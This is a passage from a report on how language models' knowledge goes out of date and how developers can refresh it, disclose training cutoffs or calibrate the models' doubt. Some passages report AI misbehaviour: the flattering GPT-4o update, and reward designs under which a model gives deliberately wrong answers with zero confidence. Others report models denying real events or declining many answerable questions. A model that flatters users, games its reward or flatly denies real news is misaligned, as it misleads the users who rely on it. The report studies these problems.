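| PyTorch documentation, current | −0.2% | +3.3% | +5.9% |

Training only on new text made the models clearly worse on older pages, and replay prevented nearly all of that decline. Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) from one update to the next. With both changes, continued training performed about as well on general web text as retraining every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation.

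Replaying old text hurt performance on PyTorch, a software library that changes quickly. Much of that text dated from before the library existed. Old text helped with mathematics, which changes slowly. This is a problem for anyone trying to reduce staleness, because replay hurts on the subjects that most need updating.

Newer methods choose more carefully what to replay. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, replay more from the sources that the model is forgetting. *When to Review* (2026) describes a schedule that brings difficult passages back sooner, as some flashcard programs do. But neither method checks whether an old passage is still true, so both could bring back an outdated rule because the model had begun to forget it, as it should.

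A model can also write its own replay text. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this eliminated forgetting in a toy model with 2 million weights that learned simple tasks like addition and sorting. That result is encouraging for knowledge that doesn't go out of date, such as arithmetic. But a model trained before Vietnam redrew its provinces would rehearse the old ones.

These models are small, and perplexity doesn't measure how often a model answers questions correctly. The results are therefore better evidence about the trade-off between old and new text than about how much a leading commercial model would forget.

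Forgetting can be much worse when the new material is narrow. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

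Their own method reduced the loss to 11%. They replaced one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots. For each new fact, training changed only the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods.

A later test found more of a trade-off. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added such a memory to a smaller model. The model's score on a medical exam rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its scores on two tests of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original results. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but caused more forgetting.

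Both studies tested whether a model could learn additional information. When a fact changes, the model must also stop giving the old answer, so forgetting it is intended.

Dhingra and colleagues found that models trained on text with dates attached remembered facts better and could be updated efficiently with new data, without retraining from scratch. Li and colleagues suggest trying this in their much larger setting.

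### Editing single facts

If only a few facts have changed, developers can edit them directly in the model. One common approach is to find the weights that most affect an answer, such as the name of Alaska's governor, and calculate a change to those weights that produces the new name. This takes some computation but doesn't require a large collection of text.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct a model's wrong answers, then graded the new answers as they would be judged in ordinary use. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

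The earlier tests had given the models too much help. If the right answer was "Horacio Coppola", the test supplied "Horacio" before scoring the second word, even if the model would have begun with another name. It also cut the answer off at the correct length. This hid the fact that, with two recent methods, models often gave the right answer and then added something false.

Success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row. Repeated edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, traced part of the problem to the edited weights, which kept growing and gave that part of the model too much influence over the output. By limiting this growth and stopping each edit earlier, they made 10,000 edits without lowering the model's scores on other tasks.

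*EngramEdit* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer method, which kept over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. But some recent methods still fail after few edits. The one in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67.3% after 20 edits to a Llama model and 59.2% after 40. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they do show that editing doesn't always do serious damage to a model.

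The number of facts that change is a harder problem. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared successive versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024. They obtained 506,035 questions with new or changed answers, more than 100,000 in a typical month. At that rate, 10,000 edits would cover about three days of changes.

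An operator wouldn't need most of the updates that Thede, Roth and colleagues tested, such as who supervised Omar Khayyám's doctorate. But even for bulk updates, they found that giving the model retrieved documents could work better than editing it. Further training combined with averaging the weights of several versions could also work better than editing.

An edit can also be incomplete. When Stanford researchers edited the year that a small model stated, the model kept using verb tenses that fit the old year. Similarly, an edit that moves Bình Dương into Ho Chi Minh City might correct the answer to a direct question but leave thousands of addresses unchanged. Every copy would then use either the old or the new boundaries, depending on how the user phrased the question.

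### Adding a notice to the instructions

The cheapest way to update what a model knows is without changing its weights, for example by adding information to its system prompt. On August 9, Willison (2026) published a notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about the suspension of two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, suspended access on June 12 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls.

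Opus 5 has a May 2026 cutoff and, according to the notice, knows about these events "only from this notice". Without the notice, it might have denied the suspension, as ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro. The notice also includes instructions to confirm the events, link to Anthropic's statement and check for newer information when the model can search. Checking is a sensible precaution because the notice is fixed text and will go out of date.

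This notice adds roughly 250 tokens to the prompt. At Anthropic's listed price of $5 per million input tokens, it costs about an eighth of a cent per session, or less when the service can reuse saved work. A thousand such notices would cost $1.25 per session and fill a quarter of the million tokens Opus 5 can read at once.

A notice can't erase anything the model has learned, but it may still affect answers to unrelated questions. In the experiments described earlier, changing a date or rewording the instructions flipped some of these answers.

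Anthropic's standing instructions also don't apply to other companies' products, so Opus 5 could confirm the suspension in the Claude app and deny it on another company's help desk. And somebody has to think of writing the notice. Anthropic had an obvious reason to correct its model about its own products, but nobody is likely to write a notice for every new ward in Vietnam.

### Faults that reach every copy

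An update to the weights or instructions can introduce a new mistake into every copy that receives it. In the best-known case, which did not involve dates, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. Its tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

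Users noticed within days. OpenAI first changed the standing instructions, which quickly limited the damage. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Restoring old weights is a good way to fix bad behavior introduced by an update. If the update also refreshed the model's knowledge, restoring the old weights brings back the old facts. A developer in that position could restore the old model and add notices about the few changes that matter most.

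Customers can avoid a faulty update by staying on a fixed version. OpenAI offers such versions, which it calls snapshots, to keep a model's behaviour consistent. A snapshot also keeps the same knowledge cutoff.

This leaves old and new versions in use side by side, and they can give different answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its line-up included models with cutoffs of June 2026, May 2026, January 2026 and February 2025. The earliest cutoff belonged to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. Suppose a main agent running on Fable 5.1 hands a batch of Vietnamese addresses to helpers running on Haiku. Vietnam's provincial reform took effect in July 2025, five months after Haiku's listed cutoff. Anthropic says Haiku's training data runs to July 2025, but it probably contains little about the reform, so the helpers may use the old provinces unless the main agent tells them about the change.

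A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed four current models that all had June 2026 cutoffs, and the line-up that includes Fable 5.2 has the same cutoffs. That should reduce disagreements within a job. But all four lack information about events after June, so asking a second Claude model is a weaker check on recent facts than it was when one had newer knowledge than another.

### Old claims in new text

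A recent crawl of the web contains many old statements. Li and colleagues found that models' knowledge of Wikipedia from a given month often peaked years after they trained on that month's crawl. They suggest this is partly because crawls pick up Wikipedia pages late. Cleaning the data can make this worse, because developers often remove near-duplicate pages. If only one figure on a page has changed and they keep the older copy, they lose the new figure.

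Pages written by older models add to the problem, as they do in search results. When a developer collects such a page in 2026, the page counts as 2026 text, and the next model may learn its old claims as recent ones. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists web pages collected up to July 2026 and text that language models generated for training. It doesn't give the share of either that was out of date, and none of the training studies above measured the effect of such text.

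Models from different companies could also repeat the same old claim if their developers train on the same outdated pages, and comparing one company's model with another's would then catch fewer errors. Common Crawl, the public archive that Li and colleagues used, is also among the sources Anthropic lists for Opus 5.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a small share of copies first. If 1% of a fleet of 10,000 copies receives an update that makes them all wrong about some question, 100 copies are wrong instead of 10,000.

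OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, though for security reasons. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing, because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. On September 3, OpenAI made it available to a limited number of organisations and planned to give other paying customers access within days.

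Each day of waiting adds a day to L for everyone who waits, so the average and maximum age of the model's knowledge rise by a day for them. AWS launched the model on September 8, five days after the first group got it. The model's knowledge was 126 days old on September 3, so the extra wait made it about 4% older. The months of training and testing beforehand add far more age, so cutting a short first stage would not be worth the small gain in freshness.

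How long the stage should last depends on how rare a fault the developers want to catch. They need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one question in a thousand. The answers must be to different questions, because copies tend to fail together on the same question.

At this stage, developers can put the same questions to the old and new versions and check each difference, which should be a changed fact, a corrected error, or a new fault. The questions should cover old facts that ought to stay the same as well as recent changes, since continued training can damage the model's knowledge of the old facts while improving its knowledge of the changes. The GPT-4o update had passed a trial with real users, but how much they liked it was a poor measure of flattery. Approval would be just as poor a measure of a knowledge refresh, because a user who doesn't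 know that a rule has changed may be happy with the old answer.

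## Telling users and models where knowledge ends

Between updates, developers can at least tell both users and the model when its training data ends (*cutoff disclosure*). A user who knows that the data ended in January can check the model's answer about a rule that changed in March. A model with the same date in its instructions can search, or warn the user that its answer may be out of date.

Anthropic lists each model's cutoff on a help page for users. Google's prompting guide for Gemini 3 Flash suggests telling the model its cutoff by adding the sentence "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025" to the standing instructions, according to a copy of the guide on Tabbit.

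Either kind of disclosure costs almost nothing. But the date has to be right, and a single date often isn't.

### One date for many sources

A stated cutoff usually describes the newest text in the training data, but a model's knowledge of a particular source can stop much earlier. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. The paper gives the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

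One study estimated effective cutoffs using monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the most extreme results, and averaged the rest by month. It took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff, because the model predicts that month's text best.

The method worked well for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia from around that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data dated from before 2023, much of it from old pages in web crawls.

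The Pile's match was partly due to its makers including the March 2020 copy three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the duplicates had an earlier and less distinct effective cutoff. Developers who want a model to reflect the latest version of a source could therefore repeat that version in the training data, though routine cleaning may remove the repeats.

The gap can be larger in newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the training cutoffs of 13 models and found an average difference of 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was May 2019 and the training cutoff was December 2023. They treated the difference as error because they wanted to find the end of the training data, but some of it may reflect a real lag in the model's knowledge of Wikipedia. The lowest perplexity shows only which version a model predicts best, so a model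 could match the 2019 pages best and still contain a good deal of information about 2023.

### Testing models on dated news

Another approach is to ask about events in date order and see where the answers get worse. This also works on commercial models that don't reveal their word probabilities. For *LLMLagBench*, researchers at the University of Lodz in Poland selected 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. They rejected questions that a model could easily answer without having read the news, such as when a public holiday falls.

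The models could reply that they didn't know. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its grades agreed well with two people's grades. An algorithm then searched for dates when the average score changed sharply. It could find several such dates for one model, which a test for a single cutoff would miss.

The table shows some of the results for 35 models.

| Model | Maker's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Scores dropped |
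|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff of January 2025 is a fair guide to where its knowledge stops, but a user who relied on that date would expect much better coverage of 2024 than the model had. Its average score fell to 0.05 in December 2024, and it declined to answer 95% of the questions about events from that month on. It also declined 47% of the questions about the 22 months before that, compared with 29% for earlier events.

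The Lodz researchers suggest that drops like the one in February 2023 come from separate phases of training. That's plausible for one model, but 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, had a drop between February 12 and 26 of that year. It would be quite a coincidence for all nine companies to have ended a training phase in those two weeks. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may have relied on the same source of text, which had less material from then on. If the cause was a shared source, asking another company's model about 2023 is a weaker check than it seems.

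Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable because models often give a date that is too early. Of the 23 models whose makers had published a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date and the other 6 gave the published date. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which was almost three years too early. That is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from text by or about that model.

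Underestimating the cutoff is probably the safer mistake, because it gives a model more reason to search. This helps less if the model keeps answering anyway. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions after its drop, and its average score on them was 0.19 out of 2. The small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%.

### When a model follows the stated date

A stated cutoff can also make a model deny something it would otherwise get right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When an added instruction gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15.

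The model seems to have known about a November visit that came after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm this, because the press was already discussing the visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. Either way, adding one line about the cutoff to the instructions changed the model's answer from a denial to the correct one, and every copy with those instructions would get the same line.

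A model's knowledge might extend past its stated cutoff, for example because the date covers only the main training data and later training on users' preferences adds a little newer information. Paleka and colleagues suggest allowing for a few extra months. They treat the release date as a firm limit on the knowledge in the weights, though a developer can still add newer facts to the system prompt.

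Google's suggested sentence could cause a similar problem after an upgrade. It matches the January 2025 cutoff that Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3.8 Flash has knowledge up to March 2026 in some subjects. A developer who switched to Flash but kept the sentence would understate the model's cutoff by 14 months in those subjects. Software could prevent this by filling in the cutoff from the model's name, much as it fills in the date from a clock.

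It's hard to say how much knowledge such a sentence would suppress. The closest evidence comes from researchers who wanted to suppress it, so that they could test a model's forecasts on events it already knew about. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models that their memory ended in a given year and that they must not use anything later. They then tried three kinds of question:

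| What the model had to set aside | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| A later event that affects the answer indirectly | When are the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

A model instructed to answer as of 2018 should say the Olympics are due in 2020. If it says 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic. The instruction mostly worked when a question asked directly about something that happened after the specified date, but mostly failed when the later event only influenced the answer. Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 scoring 48–53%.

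An operator would not want the behavior that this test counts as success. If a cutoff line gives too early a date, a model may deny a fact when a user asks about it and still rely on that fact elsewhere in the same conversation. But Gao and colleagues' instructions were much stricter than Google's sentence, so an ordinary cutoff line probably suppresses less knowledge.

The success rates also depend heavily on the test. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused the indirect questions and one of the instructions from the earlier study, but kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a stated cutoff. GPT-4o's success rate was 57%, compared with 14% in the earlier study by the same measure.

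Asai and colleagues found that a model follows a cutoff more closely if it first restates the date. On a stricter measure, this raised GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions from 51% to 65%. Asking the model to think step by step lowered its success to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up events after the cutoff. Operators could try having a model restate its cutoff, but this would also strengthen the effect of a wrong date.

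Models also differ in how well they follow the same kind of instruction. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the exact dates of about 300 unpredictable events, with a cutoff set before each event. Even when explicitly told not to use later information, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the true date 98% of the time when the cutoff was a week before the event and 72% when it was a year before. GPT-4o gave the true date 38% and 3.5% of the time. These are old models, and the percentages cover only events whose dates the model could recall without a cutoff. An operator who tests a cutoff instruction on one model therefore learns little about its effect on another.

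### "I have no record of it" and "it did not happen"

A model can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate cutoff. In *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that the model's output described the 2025 Super Bowl as yet to happen. The game took place on February 9, 2025, and the model's listed cutoff is January 2025. *LLMLagBench* gives a similar example, in which the question of when the boxer George Foreman died gets the answer that he is still alive as of 2025. He died on March 21 of that year.

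Under Bayes' rule, the weight of a missing record depends on when the event would have happened. If it would have come after the cutoff, the model has no record of it whether or not it happened, so the ratio in the earlier formula is 1 and the missing record shouldn't change the odds. For a famous event years before the cutoff, a missing record is strong evidence that it didn't happen.

The months just before a cutoff fall in between. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about events from February 2023 to December 2024, although all of those events had happened. If each refusal means the model had no record, a missing record from that period is only about twice as likely for an event that didn't happen as for one that did (1 divided by 0.47). Starting from even odds, a missing record raises the chance that the event didn't happen to 68%, which is far too low for a flat denial.

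Some tests reward a model for treating missing knowledge as proof that something never happened. Asai and colleagues took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, set a cutoff at or before the year of each event, asked whether the event had ever occurred, and counted "No" as the correct answer. The model denied the events 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 90% with their best prompt. That scoring is reasonable for simulating a model from the past, but a developer who trained a model to do well on this test would teach it to make the mistake.

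Adding a date to a denial doesn't help much, as in Perplexity's reply that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". A better reply would give the cutoff and say that the model can't tell whether the event has happened since. Operators can ask for this in the standing instructions, along with a search whenever a user mentions a possible event near or after the cutoff. The model will then sometimes reply that it can't rule out a false rumour, but that seems a minor drawback compared with telling people that real news is misinformation.

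### What the law requires

California and the EU require developers to publish dates for their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI that the public can use to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the period in which they collected the data and a notice if collection is continuing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for it includes the latest month in which the developer obtained training data.

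These are collection dates, so they can make a model look more current than it is. A developer who downloads a 2016 page in 2023 can truthfully report 2023. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gives collection dates up to July 2026, past the model's May cutoff. Neither rule requires an effective cutoff for each subject, which would be more useful to someone asking about tax. They also don't require a notice next to the model's answers, so most users will probably never see these dates.

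### Whether people act on a notice

The studies above tested models, not the people who read their answers. There is a simple reason to expect people to ignore a notice that appears under every answer, which is that it doesn't tell them which answers to check. In Nicolaysen's test on Norwegian law, 6.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were outdated. Someone who checked every answer for a newer rule would find one about once in 15 tries. (They would find many other errors along the way, but a notice about the cutoff gives no warning of those.)

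A notice is more useful if it appears only where a fact is likely to have changed. Ordinary software could add one to answers about tax rates, office holders or administrative boundaries, with a link to the official record. Answers on any subject the operator didn't think of would then lack a notice in every copy.

Still, a notice that most people ignore can be worth having, because copies tend to be wrong together. Suppose 5,000 copies give the same outdated tax rate, and each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of checking it and reporting the mistake. The chance that at least one person reports it is

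1 − 0.999^5,000 = 99.3%

The operator can then correct the rate for every new session. This works only if users can easily report a mistake and somebody reads the reports. It also helps only later users, since nearly all of the first 5,000 will already have the wrong rate.

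## Training models to be uncertain about the present

Unlike a notice under every answer, a model that is uncertain about the right facts could tell users which answers to check. If it were almost certain of Alaska's capital but only 69% sure of a minister's name, it could give the capital from memory and search for the name.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 70% confidence each, about 700 of them are right. As the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, this holds only in aggregate. The confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

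A model can be unsure about both today's date and whether a fact it learned in training still holds. Giving it access to a clock resolves only the uncertainty about the date.

### Estimating the date

Suppose developers release a model in mid-June 2026, five months after its January cutoff, and people use it at a steady rate for a year. By the earlier formula, its knowledge is 5 + 12/2 = 11 months old on average. A copy with no date in its prompt should therefore estimate the date as about mid-December 2026. Six and a half of the twelve months fall in 2026, so the chance that the year is still 2026 is only about 54%.

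A model with this expectation would have good reason to look for a clock, and no reason to treat a date in early 2027 as a sign that it is being tested. Ordinary training can instead make a model less uncertain about the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the small model they studied name the same year every time.

The estimate also depends on the model starting from the right cutoff. *LLMLagBench* lists a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an official cutoff of April 2024, but the model gave September 2022 when asked. Adding 11 months to that gives August 2023, which is eight months before the official cutoff.

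Phan and Nguyen cite earlier work in which adding both the current date and the cutoff to the prompt brought mostly small gains. Besides being given the dates, a model has to learn what the gap between them implies for each fact.

Some models don't say "Unknown" when asked about a date they can't know about. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about office holders, athletes and companies in the year 2050, for which "Unknown" was the correct answer. GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time, Llama 3 70B 29% and Llama 3 8B 2%. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because the small Qwen2.5-7B gave it 98% of the time. But 2050 is an easy case. Eleven months after a model's cutoff, most of the facts it remembers are still true, so a model that refused every question would be nearly useless.

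### How long a fact survives

Suppose a fact changes at a constant rate of k times a year. Divide t years into n short intervals. The chance that the fact survives one interval is about 1 − kt/n, so the chance that it survives all of them is (1 − kt/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

Chance that the fact still holds = exp(−kt)

If people hold an office for four years on average and the model's latest evidence about the office holder is 18 months old, the chance that the same person still holds the office is exp(−1.5/4), or about 69%.

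The age of the evidence can differ from the time since the cutoff. In mid-December 2026, a model with a January 2026 cutoff is 11 months past it, which would give 80%. But if the newest text it learned about this office dates from June 2025, the right figure is 69%.

Some systems already use this kind of formula. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes one that decides when a saved answer is too old to reuse. It sorts questions into five classes, from timeless facts to live traffic, and estimates a rate for each class from how often web pages change. The first estimates made fast-changing pages look more stable than slower ones, because many of the fastest, such as live scoreboards, blocked the program recording the changes. A longer run corrected the estimates.

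A constant rate works badly for elections, where a model needs to know the calendar more than the average rate of change. It implies that a change is equally likely in every week of a term. Eight US presidents have died in office and one has resigned in about 236 years, which suggests that a president in the middle of a term has roughly a 94% chance of still being in office 18 months later, while the constant-rate formula gives 69%. At the end of a second term, the chance of remaining in office drops to zero on a known day, but the formula still gives 37% after four years.

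*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of facts that change in different ways. The city hosting the next Winter Olympics changes on a schedule, a footballer's loan club changes now and then, and the largest economy in Africa changes for reasons that are hard to predict. The formula fits the loan club best. It treats each fact separately, so it doesn't account for reforms like Vietnam's, which made thousands of addresses out of date on the same day.

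### Training on text labelled with its date

An early way to teach models that facts change over time was to label the training text with its date. Dhingra and colleagues put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage of news and trained the model to fill in missing names and dates. The label helps a model learn that Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019, instead of blending the two.

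The training data was news from 2010 to 2018, and the tests covered 2010 to 2020. The score for facts runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Test | Without year labels | With year labels |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts, 2010–2018 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| Changing facts, 2019–2020 | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| Perplexity on news, 2019–2020 (lower is better) | 14.4 | 13.6 |

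The labelled model improved on 2019–2020 because it was better at carrying forward facts that had stayed the same. None of the models could predict changes.

The labelled model was also better at doubting facts that might be out of date. When Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the question from 2019 towards 2029, it lost confidence faster in facts that had changed before than in facts that hadn't. In a second test with 86 questions about the future, it was most uncertain about things that move often, such as the site of an annual sports event, and least uncertain about the locations of landmarks. The unlabelled model's uncertainty followed the same order, so training on news from many years seems to help even without labels.

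This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers wrote the 86 questions themselves, and their measure of uncertainty also depends on how many answers are possible. The models were small by current standards.

Much of the newer work with dated text aims instead to stop a model from using facts from after a given date. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained separate parts of a model on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every part whose slice ends after that date, which reduced errors from future knowledge by up to 15%. For a question about December 2026, it would switch nothing off, so this step doesn't address staleness.

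Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further and trained a model only on text from before 1913. They used 2,344 historical events to test both what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents similar models trained on old Polish text, also describes a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers built that series to keep hindsight out of forecasts. Developers could also use it to measure how quickly facts go out of date, by asking the 2010 and 2012 models the same question and checking whether the answer changed.

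### Predicting how long a fact will last

A developer can also train a separate program to estimate how long each fact will stay true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained one mainly on dated facts from Wikidata. On real search questions, its estimate was within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average.

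They used these estimates to lower the confidence of question-answering systems from 2018 when answering questions as of 2021. In one example, a system is 80% confident that Pink sang the anthem at the Super Bowl. There is a 90% chance that this answer has expired after three years, so the adjusted confidence is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The answer that the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building has only a 5% chance of having expired, so confidence falls from 90% to about 85%.

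The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On 322 questions, about half of which had new answers by 2021, it changed as follows:

| Adjustment | System answering from memory | System using 2018 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on each fact's duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Perfect knowledge of what had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

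The predictions roughly halved the error, but uniformly lowering confidence achieved 63% of that improvement for the first system and 88% for the second. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changed, going from 0.766 to 0.765 for one system and from 0.629 to 0.654 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The systems mostly gained a more suitable general level of doubt, which is useful, but less so than identifying which answers to doubt.

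More recent models are fairly good at recognising questions whose answers can change. Pletenev and colleagues asked 12 of them to sort real users' questions in seven languages. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and random guessing scored 0.637. A small program trained for the task scored 0.906. The models' uncertainty when answering was a much weaker guide, correlating at only 0.17 to 0.35 with whether the answer could change.

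Recognising questions whose answers change over time did little to help identify wrong answers. Pletenev and colleagues combined their program's estimate of whether an answer changes with standard measures of uncertainty. Across six question sets, the best score for spotting Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers rose by at most 0.03, and it fell on one set. Many of those errors probably had nothing to do with time, as in the test on Norwegian law.

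Elbadry and colleagues found a similar gap for outdated answers. A screen for unusually uncertain answers missed 55% of the outdated ones. When they removed the internal signal for outdated facts from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed, so the model apparently wasn't using it. Training might teach a model to use that signal when it states its confidence, though they didn't test this.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

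Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, and the scoring doesn't discourage overconfidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence and added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

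Reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest, at p², when q equals p. For the minister's name, stating 69% earns 0.48 on average and stating 100% earns 0.38. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

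Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions, sometimes after removing the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table shows the model's calibration error on those questions and on six other sets.

| Training | Trained task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Better calibration reduced accuracy on the trained task only slightly, from 63.0% without the confidence reward to 62.1% with it. The 0.21 figure is probably the better guide to outdated facts, unless developers train on those specifically. Outdated facts may also be harder, because a model can detect that a paragraph is missing from its prompt, but there is no such gap when it recalls a minister who has since been replaced.

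The design of the reward makes a big difference. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a model rewarded only for how well its confidence matches its correctness learns to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns a perfect score. A small model trained this way got almost nothing right, even on easy mathematics problems where training with a reward for correctness gave 95% accuracy.

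Doubling the penalty in Damani and colleagues' formula can reward a model for answering wrong on purpose. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its best expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward, 0. With this formula, accuracy on one set of reading questions fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. A model trained this way on changing facts might stop giving a remembered name once it was more likely wrong than right. An operator might want that, but it should be a deliberate choice.

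*ConfTuner* (2025) trains stated confidence with a similar penalty but without reinforcement learning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence stated during a model's reasoning.

Of these experiments, one on forecasting comes closest to training doubt about the present. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether the United States would suspend or end its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The model read only articles from before a cutoff, and its reward depended on what happened afterwards. On 965 new questions, the reward formula that worked best for calibration, out of five, reduced calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043. The model's score for telling which events would happen rose only from 0.725 to 0.741.

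*AlphaBet* (2026), another paper on forecasting, calls these two problems the reporting gap and the information gap. A reporting gap is the difference between the confidence a model states and the confidence its information supports, and confidence rewards can close it. An information gap comes from lacking relevant information, so only new information can close it.

Developers could adapt the forecasting method to remembered facts. They would limit a model to information from before a chosen date, ask it whether an office holder or tax rate was still the same a year later, and score its confidence against the official record.

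### When a check is worth its cost

Let p now be the chance that a fact has changed, E the cost of giving an outdated answer, and C the cost of checking. Answering from memory has an expected cost of p × E. If a check always finds the right answer, its only cost is C. Checking therefore pays when

p × E > C

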